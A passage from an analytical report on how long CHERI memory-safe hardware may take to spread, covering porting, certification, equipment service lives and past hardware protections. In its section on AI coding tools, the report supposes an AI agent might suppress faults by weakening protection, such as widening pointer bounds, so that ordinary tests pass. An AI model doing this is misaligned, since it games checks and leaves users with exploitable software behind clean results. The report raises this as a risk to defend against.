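Just-in-time compilers, the parts of browsers and language runtimes that generate machine code while a program runs, are harder still. Recompiling one produces a CHERI program that still generates code for ordinary pointers, so developers have to rewrite the part that generates code. This helps explain why V8 needed about 18 times as many changes per line as the rest of Chromium. Linux has a related problem with BPF, a system for loading small programs into the kernel. Edge reports that the BPF compiler does not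 support capabilities and that the developers still have to decide how to handle existing BPF binaries.

### Certification

Certification could take longer than porting. Recompiling changes the machine code throughout a product, and moving to CHERI will usually also change the processor, compiler and operating system. Makers of relays, infusion pumps or flight computers would therefore have to repeat much of their testing and update the safety case, the documented argument that the product is safe.

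According to Faily, CHERI systems would be difficult to certify for aircraft. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls for evidence such as requirements, design models and test plans. CHERI relies on open-source software that often lacks these documents, a gap Faily calls "prohibitive". Unexplained behaviour on the Morello boards would also have made certification difficult, although a production chip should be more stable.

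The maker also has to decide what happens after a CHERI fault. One team in the defence trial noted that an unusual operating condition could push its software past the boundary of a protected area and trigger an exception. A flight computer can't just stop when that happens, so its engineers would have to design a safe recovery and show that it works. That is new safety work beyond repeating old tests.

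Nobody appears to have published figures on how long it takes to recertify an existing product after a move to CHERI, probably because no one has done it yet. Comparable figures for other processor changes in industrial, medical and aviation equipment are also hard to find. One to three years is a reasonable working assumption for industrial and medical equipment, and aircraft may take longer, but these are only guesses.

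A newly designed relay has to pass certification whether or not it uses CHERI, and the lead time of at least five years already allows for that, so certification time shouldn't be added again to the product dates given earlier. Recertification matters more when a maker puts a CHERI chip into a model it already sells. Many makers will probably wait for their next full redesign, when they would have to pay for certification anyway.

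### Can AI tools shorten the work?

No one seems to have published measurements of how much AI coding tools speed up CHERI porting, but the work suits them well. The compiler warns about many of the lines that need attention, most fixes are short, and many remaining mistakes cause a fault close to the bug. An AI agent can make a change, rebuild the program, run the tests and try again. It can also search the scattered documentation that slowed down the defence teams.

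The main risk is that an agent stops a fault by weakening the protection, for example by giving a pointer wider bounds than it needs. The program would pass its ordinary tests but remain open to attack. Human developers can make the same mistake, and Faily warns that unstable tools might lead them to make insecure changes just to keep an application running. Companies would need tests that try to access memory outside the intended bounds.

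AI will probably save more labour than calendar time in shared projects. If agents did nine-tenths of a port like Chromium's, they would save about 16 staff months. FreeBSD's maintainers would still have to review the patches and wait for the next major release, and Linux's maintainers would still want a frozen standard. But a company can accept changes to its private code as soon as it trusts them, so AI might cut a one-year port to a few months. AI might also help engineers reconstruct lost source code from a binary, although they would still have to check that the new version behaves like the old one.

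AI can save less time on certification. AI tools can draft requirements, write tests and link each test to the requirement it covers. They could also produce much of the missing documentation for open-source libraries. But assessors also want evidence that the original developers followed a sound process, and documents written years later can't prove that they did. Laboratory tests, customer trials and the assessor's review take time too. If certification takes two years, AI might save several months of preparation, but it is unlikely to reduce the total to a few weeks.

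## How long do servers, phones, controllers and embedded devices stay in service?

Once a protected product is on sale, the next delay is how long owners keep their old equipment. Few owners publish records of this. Most published figures measure something related, such as a company's depreciation period, the time until a person buys a newer model, or the mean age of the units in use.

Dividing the number of units in use by annual sales gives a rough check on service life. If a country has 100 million units in use and buys 10 million a year, each lasts about ten years on average. This method underestimates service life when the number in use is growing, because some new units don't replace old ones.

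### Servers at the largest cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each assign their servers an accounting life, the number of years over which they spread the purchase cost. A company that pays $12,000 for a server records an expense of $3,000 a year if it assumes a four-year life, and $2,000 a year if it assumes six. The server may stay in service for more or less time than its accounting life.

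Amazon (2026) and Microsoft give their useful-life figures in their latest annual reports, and Meta (2025) announced its current figure with its 2024 results. Fortune (2026) puts the figure at roughly five or six years for all four companies. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*, both compiled from company filings, list the earlier changes.

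| Company | Accounting life of servers | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | From 4 to 5 in 2022, to 6 in 2024, and back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | From 4 to 6 in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 5 or 6 years | From 4 to 6 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | From about 5 in January 2025 |

A company can change these figures without changing its hardware. Amazon's move from five years to six in 2024 raised its net income for the year by $2.5 billion. In January 2025 it went back to five years for some of its equipment because AI was making technology change faster. The same month, Meta lengthened its estimate of how long its servers last, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The two companies buy broadly similar hardware, so a difference of half a year between their figures probably means little.

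Actual use seems to be slightly longer. According to All About Industries' *Decommissioned, But Not Obsolete*, Meta typically replaces servers after five to seven years. It reuses some memory from old servers in new ones, because memory modules can last 10 to 14 years. Meta has also extended the life of some non-AI servers to seven years, according to CTech's *The AI spending surge has a catch* (2026).

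AI servers may leave service sooner. According to Fortune, Brightman thinks AI hardware stops earning enough to justify its cost well before the end of the five or six years over which companies depreciate it. But a server that no longer covers its full cost can still be worth running once its owner has paid for it. The owner has a stronger reason to remove it when a newer machine could make better use of the same space and electricity.

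About six years therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for how long the large cloud companies keep servers in service. The estimate would be lower if AI servers came to make up most of their fleets and stopped being useful after three or four years.

### Servers in ordinary company data centres

Data centre operators typically keep servers for about 41 months, according to the best recent survey, the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). That is down from a peak of 44 months in 2023 but up from about 36 months in 2015.

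The 41-month figure looks too low. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) breaks down the answers to the same question. A third of operators replace servers after three years or less, 18% wait six years or more, and the rest replace them after four or five years. If everyone in the lowest group waits exactly three years and everyone in the highest group exactly six, the average is 50 to 52 months. For the average to be 41 months, the lowest group would have to replace its servers after less than a year, which is hard to believe.

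The survey also gives every operator equal weight, so a company with 50 machines counts as much as one with 50,000. About half of the respondents run their own company's data centre, and only 6% work for cloud or hosting providers. Respondents were asked how often they "typically" refresh servers, so their answers probably miss old machines that nobody has got round to replacing. A company may also sell its old servers to a buyer who runs them for several more years. Five years is probably closer to the full service life than three and a half.

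Donnellan and colleagues explain that companies kept servers longer in the years up to 2023 partly because Intel's new processors weren't much better than the old ones. Companies began replacing servers sooner when Intel and its competitor AMD released faster chips, and when demand for AI grew. Performance seems to drive most of these decisions, so few companies may replace their servers early to get CHERI's protection if the new machines run no faster than the old ones.

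### Phones

Surveys of phone buyers usually measure how long owners wait before buying another phone, which seems to be about three to four years in richer countries. The old phone often stays in use after that, because the owner sells it, trades it in or gives it to a relative.

Suppose people keep new phones for 3.5 years, and half of those phones then go to second owners who use them for another 2.5 years. The mean service life is 4.75 years, although a survey of the original buyers would give 3.5.

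Sales figures suggest a similar answer. In the years before 2026, manufacturers shipped about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. Roughly 4.5 billion people own one, which implies that a phone lasts a little under four years, but this doesn't count second phones. Mobile networks have about seven billion smartphone subscriptions, which implies nearly six years, but some phones carry two subscriptions. The inputs are round numbers, and a central estimate of five years falls between these two estimates.

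Vendors' update periods are now often longer than that. Google promises seven years of updates for Pixel phones from the Pixel 8 onward, and Samsung promises the same for its main Galaxy models from the S24 onward. The period normally starts when the model first goes on sale, so someone who buys a Pixel two years after its launch gets about five years of updates. Since June 2025, EU rules have required makers that provide operating-system updates to keep offering them free for at least five years after they stop selling a model. Many older and cheaper phones have much shorter support, and people keep using them after it ends.

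Longer software support makes old phones safer, but it also gives people less reason to replace them. If the first protected phones go on sale in 2032, someone who buys an ordinary phone in 2031 with seven years of updates could reasonably keep it until 2038.

### The 2026 memory shortage

AI companies are buying so much memory that everyone else pays more for it and waits longer. In August 2026, CBINews' *IT基础设施短缺将持续至2027年底，企业如何渡过难关* reported that memory prices had risen by 50% to 200% and that some servers cost more than twice as much as before. Equipment that used to arrive in 30 to 45 days was taking 6 to 18 months. One analyst in the article advised companies to run their servers for six to seven years.

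This has probably lengthened server lives already, and Meta's seven-year servers are the clearest example. The Uptime survey ran in spring 2026, so it may have missed much of the effect. Companies that planned to replace servers this year may also have reported their normal schedule, which they then couldn't keep.

The evidence for phones is weaker. The same article puts the rise in PC prices at 35% to 45%, and phones need memory too, so higher prices should lead some people to delay replacing theirs. But there seems to be no published figure for 2026 on how much longer people are keeping their phones because of the shortage. As a rough guide, if sales fell by 10% and stayed at that level while the number of phones in use didn't change, the mean service life would eventually rise from 5 years to about 5.6.

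The memory maker Micron expects the memory shortage to tighten through 2028 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). That is still several years before the earliest plausible date for protected servers and phones, so the shortage won't directly slow their spread. But if companies postpone purchases until 2029 or 2030, they will fill their data centres with new unprotected servers just before protected ones become available, and many of those servers will stay in service until about 2036.

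### Industrial controllers and protective relays

Operational technology lasts much longer than office equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, last revised in 2023 by NIST, the US standards institute, gives a lifetime of three to five years for ordinary IT components and 10 to 15 years for operational technology. These figures are rules of thumb that help explain why the two need different security measures, and NIST doesn't present them as survey results.

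SCI Semiconductor's *ICENI* (2026), a brochure for the company's microcontroller, gives a higher figure of 15 to 30 years for programmable logic controllers but cites no source. SCI also has a reason to prefer a high number, because it sells the chip partly on the argument that old controllers are hard to patch.

The NIST and SCI ranges meet at 15 years, which is a reasonable central estimate for controllers. Some will last far longer. A controller that runs one pump in a dry cabinet is under less strain than one on a hot, vibrating production line, and its owner may have no reason to think about it until it fails.

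Protective relays probably last longer still. Older electromechanical relays, which have moving parts and no software, can work for 40 years or more. Modern digital relays have power supplies and other electronic parts that age faster, and electricity companies commonly plan to replace them after 15 to 20 years. Not all companies keep to that plan, so 20 years seems a fair central estimate of digital relays' actual service life.

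A relay's mean time between failures is a misleading guide to how long it will stay in service. Makers sometimes quote figures of more than 100 years. A figure of 100 years means that about one relay in 100 fails each year during the relays' normal working life. A typical relay won't necessarily last a century, because the failure rate rises as parts wear out, and most owners replace relays for other reasons before then.

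### What surveys of equipment age leave out

Statistics on ageing infrastructure mostly describe equipment that has no processor. According to an often repeated US Department of Energy figure, about 70% of the country's large power transformers are at least 25 years old, but the relay protecting one of them may be only five years old. Similarly, surveys of water systems tend to focus on pipes, which can be several times as old as the controllers that run the pumps.

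Official statistics on manufacturing equipment usually estimate its age from past investment and weight it by value. An expensive press therefore counts for far more than the controller inside it, even though the controller is the part that matters here. The statistics also wouldn't show if the owner replaced the controller halfway through the press's life.

A better survey would ask operators for the model, processor and installation date of every controller and relay. No public survey of this kind seems to cover electricity, water or manufacturing as a whole. Many operators would struggle to answer one because they don't have a complete list of their own devices. Those that do may not want to publish it, because attackers could use it to learn which old models to look for.

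### Why operators keep old equipment

The price of a new controller is often a small part of the cost of replacing it. Suppose a factory makes $50,000 worth of product an hour and has to stop for eight hours while engineers install and test a $10,000 controller. If the factory can't make up the lost production later, the shutdown costs up to $400,000, or 40 times the controller's price.

Operators avoid most of this cost by waiting for a planned shutdown. Some continuous plants, such as refineries, shut a major unit only once every few years. If a plant shuts down every five years and the new controller isn't ready in time, the old one has to stay for another five. Engineers also have many other jobs to finish during the shutdown, and replacing a controller that still works is unlikely to be a priority.

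Devices at remote sites also take longer to replace. Remote terminal units monitor and control equipment in places such as pumping stations and pipeline junctions, and SCI Semiconductor says a visit after a crash may take days to arrange and carry out. A company with thousands of these sites needs years to visit them all, even if it has already bought the new units.

Spare parts also keep old designs in use. When a controller fails, the quickest repair is to fit an identical one from the storeroom, because it works with the existing wiring, software and settings. Owners often buy extra spares when a manufacturer announces that it will stop making a model, and they can find more on the second-hand market. A unit installed in 2035 could easily have a processor designed in 2015. The old design would then stay in use for longer than the service life of any single unit.

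Switching to a different model means repeating work the operator has already done. Engineers who replace a protective relay with a different model have to transfer the settings, check that the new relay responds correctly to faults, and confirm that it works with the relays around it. A drug manufacturer that changes a controller has to show that its process still produces the same product. Hospitals and railways have similar obligations. An operator with a tested configuration may reasonably see a new controller as riskier than the old one, particularly if the old one has never caused a problem.

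Electricity and water companies also have to fit replacements into budgets that a regulator has approved. They usually recover the cost of equipment from customers over its expected life. If a company spreads the cost of a $5,000 relay over 20 years, it still has $2,000 left to recover after 12 years. A regulator might let the company charge customers for that $2,000 as well as for the new relay, but the company would need to justify the extra cost. It can avoid this by keeping the old relay until its cost has been recovered.

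A long service life can also be a reason to buy CHERI because, as DSIT pointed out, the owner has more years in which to save on patching. This favours CHERI when an owner is already choosing a new controller. It gives much less reason to replace one that works, because the owner would pay all the costs of replacement years early.

### Smart meters

Smart electricity meters typically last about 15 years, though utilities plan for anywhere from about 10 to 20. Italy's largest electricity distributor, an early adopter, installed most of its first smart meters between 2001 and 2006 and began replacing them with a second generation in 2017. Many of the first meters therefore stayed in service for 11 to 20 years.

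The communications equipment may have a shorter life than the meter. Many British smart meters communicate through a separate hub that uses 2G or 3G mobile networks, which the country's operators plan to switch off by 2033. Installers can replace the hub without replacing the meter. Because the hub is the part that faces the network, the replacement could add a protected processor where the system is exposed, if one were available in time.

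Utilities also install meters in waves, which makes an average turnover rate misleading. A country with 15-year meters would replace about 7% of them each year if it had bought them steadily. But if it installed nearly all of them between 2020 and 2025, it would replace very few until about 2035 and then most of them by 2040. Protected meters that went on sale in 2034 would be available for those replacements, but if they went on sale in 2041, most households would have to wait until the 2050s to get one.

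### Vehicles

The average car or light truck on American roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility, which tracks vehicle registrations. This is one of the best measurements for any kind of equipment, because owners have to register their vehicles. It is the average age of vehicles still in use, so their service life must be longer.

Americans have roughly 290 million of these vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, which implies an average life of about 18 years. If every vehicle lasted exactly 18 years, the mean age of those in use would be nine. The actual mean is higher because some vehicles last far longer than others, and because Americans bought unusually few new ones in the early 2020s.

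A modern car contains dozens of processors, and most of them stay in it until the car is scrapped. A garage that replaces a faulty control unit normally fits the same model, or a compatible one, for the same reason that a factory does. Exporters send many used cars to poorer countries, where they may run for years after leaving the first country's register, so cars worldwide could stay in service longer than the American figures imply.

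### Medical devices

Medical devices vary widely in how long they stay in service. The FBI warned American hospitals in 2022 that medical hardware often remains in use for 10 to 30 years, and that its software may lose support much earlier. Large machines such as MRI scanners are expensive to replace and can run for well over a decade. Infusion pumps are cheaper and far more numerous, and hospitals tend to keep them for about ten years.

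Counting every device equally would therefore give a mean service life near the bottom of the FBI's range, perhaps 12 years, and weighting by cost would give a higher one. Batteries also limit how long implanted devices stay in service. A pacemaker's battery usually lasts about a decade, and a surgeon then has to replace the whole unit. Patients would be unlikely to want an extra operation just to get a safer processor, unless the old one had a serious flaw.

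### Routers and other network equipment

Households have little reason to replace a working router. Some get a new one when they change internet provider or buy a faster connection, while others wait until it breaks. Six years is a plausible average service life, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Some routers stay in use much longer. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were taking over old home routers and selling access to other criminals, who used them to hide behind the owners' internet connections. It said that routers from 2010 or earlier were probably no longer getting updates from their makers. Routers that old may be unusual, but they are among the easiest targets on the internet.

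Companies have more reason to follow a schedule. Amazon extended the accounting life of its networking equipment from five years to six in 2022, then shortened it for some equipment in 2025. Telecoms operators probably keep much of their equipment for about ten years, given how long they need to earn back its cost. The memory shortage also affects this equipment. CBINews reported that the research firm Gartner expected the price of companies' network equipment to rise by more than 20% in 2026 and by another 3% to 5% in 2027.

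### Estimated service lives

The table gives low, central and high estimates of the mean service life for each kind of equipment. These are judgements based on the evidence above, and are used as replacement periods to estimate when most systems will be protected.

| Equipment | Low (years) | Central (years) | High (years) | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers at large cloud companies | 4 | 6 | 7 | Good for accounting lives, limited for actual removal |
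| Servers in company data centres | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | Fair: a large survey, but it counts operators |
| Phones | 3 | 5 | 7 | Fair: sales are well known, second owners are not |
| Home routers and simple connected devices | 3 | 6 | 10 | Poor |
| Telecoms equipment | 7 | 10 | 15 | Poor: mostly assumption |
| Medical devices | 8 | 12 | 20 | Poor: wide variation between devices |
| Smart meters | 10 | 15 | 20 | Fair: planned lives and a few completed replacements |
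| Industrial controllers | 10 | 15 | 25 | Poor: rules of thumb and a vendor's figure |
| Cars and light trucks | 15 | 18 | 22 | Good for the United States, weaker elsewhere |
| Digital protective relays | 15 | 20 | 30 | Poor: mostly planned lives |

Some units will fall well outside these ranges. If the service lives of a company's controllers are spread evenly between 5 and 25 years, the average is 15 years, but a quarter of the controllers will still be in use after 20. If the company put the longest-lasting ones in places that are hard to reach, those may also be the hardest to patch.

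The evidence is weakest for industrial controllers and relays, which matter most for critical infrastructure. The high and low estimates differ by 15 years for controllers, compared with only four for phones. Even a small sample of installation and removal dates from electricity and water companies could narrow the range for controllers considerably.

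## How fast did earlier hardware protections spread?

Software often took years to start using earlier hardware protections because operating systems and programs weren't ready or their developers worried about crashes and slowdowns. Intel abandoned one protection that almost no software had used.

The table covers four protections and Apple's move to 64-bit iPhones, which resembles CHERI because developers had to recompile their apps for larger pointers. Dates marked † are unsourced, and those marked "about" are estimates.

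| Change | Announced | First product | On by default | In most units in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory in PCs | 2000† | 2003† | 2004†, for Windows' own programs | About 2009† |
| Intel's shadow stack | 2016† | 2020† | 2021†, for some browsers on Windows | Chips about 2025†, most programs not yet |
| Intel's MPX bounds checking | 2013† | 2015† | Never | Never |
| Arm's memory tagging in phones | 2018 | 2023 | 2025, on new iPhones only | Not yet |
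| 64-bit iPhones | 2011† | 2013† | 2015†, for new apps | About 2016† |

### Non-executable memory

Many attackers used to send machine code to a program as data, then use a memory bug to make the processor jump to it. Non-executable memory stops that code from running. The operating system marks each page of memory as code or data, and the processor will not run anything on a data page.

AMD built this into its 64-bit PC processors, which went on sale in 2003, and Intel followed a year later. Microsoft added support to Windows XP in a free update in 2004, so people who already had a suitable chip got the protection too. Most programs needed no changes because they never run their own data as code. Just-in-time compilers were the main exception.

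Even so, Microsoft cautiously turned the protection on for Windows' own components and left most other programs to opt in. Internet Explorer, one of the most attacked programs of the time, did not use it by default until 2009. The easiest of these changes therefore took about nine years from its announcement to reach most PCs, and some important programs took just as long to start using it.

### Intel's shadow stack

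Attackers often try to overwrite the saved addresses where a program continues after each function ends. A shadow stack is a second copy of these addresses in memory that ordinary instructions can't change. When a function ends, the processor compares the two copies of its saved address and raises a fault if they differ.

Intel announced its shadow stack in 2016 and sold the first chips with it in 2020. Windows supported it at about the same time, but only for programs that their developers had marked as compatible. Linux did not support it for ordinary programs until 2023, and most distributions then left it turned off.

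Few programs need new source code to work with a shadow stack, but some change return addresses for legitimate reasons, so developers have to test their programs. Libraries cause further delay because, on Linux, a program normally gets the protection only if all the libraries it loads at start-up are marked as compatible. A company with an old binary from a supplier would have a similar problem with CHERI, though a program that loses its shadow stack at least keeps running.

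### Intel's MPX

Of the earlier protections, MPX was the closest to CHERI in purpose. It checked pointers against the bounds of their objects, and needed a new chip and recompiled programs.

The main difference is that CHERI stores a pointer's bounds inside the pointer, while MPX kept them in separate tables in memory. This kept pointers the same size and let new code share data with old code. But if an old library changed a pointer, the table still held the previous pointer's bounds, and MPX skipped the check when the two didn't match. In multithreaded programs, one thread could also read a pointer after another had changed it but before the bounds were updated.

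Table lookups in Intel's MPX were slow, and programs often took at least 50% longer to run. MPX did not provide temporal safety, and developers could already find many of the same bugs with software testing tools that ran on any computer. The GCC compiler dropped MPX in 2019, Linux did so in 2020, and Intel left it out of newer chips.

Linux and GCC both supported MPX before the first chips went on sale in 2015, so a lack of tools doesn't explain its failure. CHERI's design avoids MPX's mismatched bounds and most of its slow lookups. But like MPX, it requires developers to recompile their software for a benefit that most of their customers won't notice.

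### How memory tagging differs from capabilities

Arm's memory tagging gives each small block of memory a number from 0 to 15 and puts the same number in any pointer to that block. The two numbers have to match, whereas CHERI's one-bit tag only shows that a capability is genuine.

Suppose a program requests two 16-byte blocks, and the allocator, the code that assigns memory, returns neighbouring blocks tagged 5 and 9. The pointer to the first block is also tagged 5. If the program uses it to write one byte past the end of that block, it reaches memory tagged 9, and the processor raises a fault. If the program frees the first block, the allocator can change the block's tag to 12 before reusing it, so an old pointer tagged 5 no longer works.

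But a bug might send the pointer to a distant block that is also tagged 5. With 16 possible tags, the tags match about one time in sixteen, and the processor then allows the access. CHERI would always block that access because the address is outside the pointer's bounds. An attacker who learns the right tag can also put it into a forged pointer. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a description of the tagging system in the iPhone 17, researchers have used leaked tags to get around tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel on Google's Pixel phones.

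Tagging is easier to adopt because the tag fits into spare bits at the top of an ordinary pointer, so pointers stay 8 bytes long, records keep their layout, and old libraries work with new programs. A phone maker has to change only the kernel and the allocator to protect the blocks of memory that programs request while they run. Developers need to recompile a program only if they also want tags on the arrays it keeps on the stack.

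The drawbacks are smaller than CHERI's but still matter. Arm's design stores a 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes, which uses about 3% of the tagged memory, and checking the tags takes time. Tagging also crashes programs that contain memory bugs, including bugs that have never caused visible trouble. This may be the biggest obstacle for a phone maker, because users will blame the phone if an app that used to work starts crashing.

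### From specification to default use

Arm proposed memory tagging in 2018 (Brand, 2023), and Google worked with Arm on the technology from that year (Google, 2023). Apple dates the published specification to 2019. Brand, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, tested early chips from mid-2022. Google's Pixel 8, launched in October 2023, was the first production phone on which owners could turn tagging on (Brand, 2023).

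At first this was an option for developers. Even in late 2026, neither Android nor Google's Pixel software used tagging by default. *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards*, a notice from the developers of that privacy-focused version of Android, reports that Google uses tagging for a few processes when the owner turns on Advanced Protection Mode, an optional setting in Android 16. Other apps get it only if their developers opt in.

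GrapheneOS, a small project, began using memory tagging across its operating system the month the Pixel 8 went on sale. Google still had not done so three years later. GrapheneOS has an easier job in one respect, because its users chose it for security and are probably more willing to tolerate crashing apps. But its example suggests that the software wasn't especially hard to write, and that Google's delay was mostly a choice about speed, cost and reliability.

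Support can also disappear from one model to the next. The Pixel 11 launched in August 2026 without support for tagging, and GrapheneOS concluded that Google had almost certainly left it out of the hardware to save money. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* that a software update turned tagging on in December. The chips must have had the feature all along, but for more than three months nobody could use it.

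Apple took longer to release its first product but then turned tagging on for every buyer. Its engineers decided that Arm's original version was too weak, partly because the processor did not check accesses to untagged memory such as global variables. They worked with Arm on an enhanced version, which Arm released in 2022. Apple's attack team tested the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype chips.

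Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement is always on in every iPhone 17 model and the iPhone Air. It covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes. To limit overhead, Apple relies on its allocators to keep different types of data apart and uses tags only for smaller blocks that the allocators can't separate. Apple also gave up chip area, processor speed and memory to make constant checking fast enough.

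These dates support the five-to-six-year lead time DSIT gave for phones. Google's first phone with memory tagging came five years after Arm's proposal, and Apple spent about five years on its version. Neither company had to wait for app developers to recompile their apps, so a CHERI phone could easily take longer.

### The share of phones with tagging on

About 4% of the phones in use had tagging switched on by late 2026, and nearly all of them were iPhones. This is an estimate, since no one seems to publish the figure.

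iPhones make up 19.6% of smartphones in use according to GSMA Intelligence's *Global Smartphone Market*, and about 24% according to Counterpoint figures that SamMobile (2026) reported. By the end of November 2026, the iPhone 17 had been on sale for about 14 months. If iPhones last five years on average, the central estimate given earlier for all phones, roughly 23% of the iPhones in use were sold during those 14 months.

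Some of those were older models that Apple still sold. The iPhone 17 family led the world's best-selling phones in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *Q1 2026 Smartphone Market*. Three-quarters is therefore a reasonable guess for the share of recent iPhones that have tagging, assuming Apple kept it in later models. That gives 17.5% of iPhones, or between 3.4% and 4.2% of all phones. Allowing for uncertainty about service life and the mix of models, the share of all phones could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%.

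Android phones add almost nothing. Google's phones are about 1% of those in use, according to the same Counterpoint figures. If half of them support tagging and one owner in ten has turned on Advanced Protection Mode, they add 0.05% of phones in use. Other Android phones, including those with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip, have begun to support tagging. However, Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* explains that developers must restart some devices in a special mode to use tagging.

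Even a phone with tagging on is only partly protected, because most apps that owners install still don't use it. If Android makers never turn tagging on by default, the share of phones with it on can't rise much above a quarter, however many new iPhones Apple sells.

### Safety features in cars

Cars provide the best evidence on how quickly a new feature spreads through equipment already in use. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group that American insurers fund, combines registration data with records of which models have which features.

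The table uses data from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). Years are counted from the first model year. Most of the halfway dates are interpolated between the institute's figures, and dates after 2023 are forecasts.

| Feature | First model year | Requirement for new cars | Share of registered cars in 2023 | Half of cars | 95% of cars |
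|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | Mandate, 2011 | 80% | About 2015 (20 years) | 2034 (39 years) |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | Mandate, 2018 | 57% | About 2021 (19 years) | 2040 (38 years) |
| Front automatic braking | 2006 | Industry commitment, 2022 | 28% | 2028 (22 years) | 2045 (39 years) |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | None | 30% | About 2028 (21 years) | 2045 (38 years) |
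| Lane departure warning | 2005 | None | 28% | About 2028 (23 years) | 2045 (40 years) |
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | None | 47% | About 2024 (29 years) | 2043 (48 years) |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | None | 7% | Unclear | After 2050 |

The figure for stability control includes cars on which it was optional, so the true share is somewhat lower. For the other features, the institute used the records of 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers chose the option.

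A newer forecast is similar. According to the National Safety Council, the institute's May 2025 update predicted that by 2029, 78% of registered cars would have rear cameras and 55% would have front automatic braking.

Most features take about 20 to 30 years to reach half of the cars on the road. That is longer than the average car's life of about 18 years, because carmakers don't add a new feature to every model at once. Front automatic braking was standard on only 6% of new model lines in the 2015 model year, nine years after it first appeared, and on 78% by 2023. Each model line counts equally in these percentages, however few cars it sells, so they are only a rough guide to the share of new cars sold with the feature.

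The dates given earlier for products protected by CHERI are dates of first volume sale, when most competing products will probably still have ordinary processors. If relay makers behaved like carmakers, CHERI could take 10 or 15 years to go from a few percent of new relays to most of them.

### What a mandate changes

Mandated features reached half of all cars only slightly sooner than most other features, but American regulators acted late. Rear cameras were already standard or optional on 88% of new model lines by the 2014 model year, four years before they became compulsory. The mandate could therefore do little to bring forward the date when half of all cars had cameras, although it did ensure that the last few models got them.

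The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015) compared its normal forecasts with forecasts under a hypothetical rule requiring each feature on all 2016 models. The largest gain was six years. Front crash prevention, which includes systems that only warn the driver, would reach 95% of cars in 2039 instead of 2045.

The gain is only six years because the rule covers every new car but doesn't affect the old ones. Stability control should reach 95% of cars 23 years after its mandate, rear cameras 22 years after theirs, and front crash prevention 23 years after the hypothetical one. A mandate can remove the slow start, but owners still take more than two decades to replace nearly all their existing cars.

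A feature can also stall without a mandate. The share of new model lines with curve-adaptive headlights as standard fell between 2015 and 2020. The institute suggests that carmakers had less reason to fit them once ordinary LED headlights could earn the best safety ratings. CHERI could stall in the same way if equipment makers decide that memory tagging or safer programming languages are good enough.

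The institute's forecast dates have moved later over time. In 2015, it expected stability control to reach 95% of cars in 2032, and by 2024 it expected 2034. One likely reason is that it now assumes new registrations will grow by 0.7% a year, compared with 2% in the earlier forecast. In its model, the share of cars with a feature approaches 100% very slowly, so the dates for reaching 95% are less reliable than those for reaching 50%. No feature had yet reached every car, and the institute notes that some people keep old cars as collectables.

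### Features that owners switch off

Drivers may turn off the safety features in their cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked nearly 2,400 cars that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., and found lane departure systems switched on in 87% of them (*Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, 2024). In a similar study several years earlier, the figure was 51%.

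These losses multiply. In 2023, lane departure warning was standard or optional on 41% of registered cars, but only about 28% had it. If drivers left it on in 87% of those cars, it was working in about 24% of all registered cars. At the earlier rate of 51%, it would have been working in only 14%.

Carmakers got more drivers to leave safety systems on mainly by making them less annoying and harder to turn off. Many replaced beeps with vibrations and moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu. Front crash prevention, which drivers often can't disable, was on in 96% of cars, while audible speed warnings were on in only 14% of the cars that had them.

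Phones show the same difference between protection that is always on and protection that owners have to choose. The default will matter even more for CHERI than for tagging, because a CHERI machine can run legacy binaries normally for years without protecting them, and its owner may not know. Counting CHERI chips would therefore overstate the number of protected machines, possibly by a lot in the early years.

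### Which cases resemble CHERI?

Non-executable memory and tagging make CHERI's prospects look better than they are. Each needed a new chip, but an operating system could then protect many existing programs. CHERI can't give its full protection to any program until someone recompiles it. The shadow stack is a closer match because a single incompatible library can keep a whole program from using it, though most developers have much less to change than they would for CHERI.

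MPX is the closest match to CHERI among the earlier protections, since it needed new chips and rebuilt software to check bounds. Its failure is a reason for caution, but one failed product is little evidence about CHERI's chances, especially since MPX was slow and gave weak protection.

The move to 64-bit iPhones is more encouraging, because it took four years. Pointers doubled from 4 bytes to 8, and a 64-bit app couldn't load a 32-bit library, so developers had to recompile their apps and every library they used. Apple sold the first 64-bit iPhone in 2013, required new apps to support 64-bit in 2015, and dropped support for 32-bit apps in 2017.

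But Apple controlled the processor, the operating system, the main compiler and the only official app store. It could reject any app that hadn't been recompiled. The new phones were also faster, so customers had a reason to buy them that had nothing to do with pointers. Apple could probably repeat much of this with CHERI, but no company has similar control over protective relays, because the chipmaker, relay maker, software suppliers and electricity company are usually separate businesses.

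Cars are the best guide to replacement in operational technology. They last 18 years on average, between the central estimates for industrial controllers and digital relays, and many separate companies make cars. They are a poor guide for phones and servers, which owners replace three or four times as often.

In other ways, the comparison with cars probably makes CHERI's adoption look faster than it would be. A driver can see a rear camera and may pay extra for it, and insurers can measure whether automatic braking reduces claims. A relay buyer can't see that an attack failed because of CHERI, and there are too few known attacks on relays to show a difference in the statistics. CHERI also requires outside developers to rebuild years of old software, which a rear camera doesn't.

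These comparisons share a bias because they include only protections that reached commercial products. CHERI has not yet got past the prototype stage for phones and servers.

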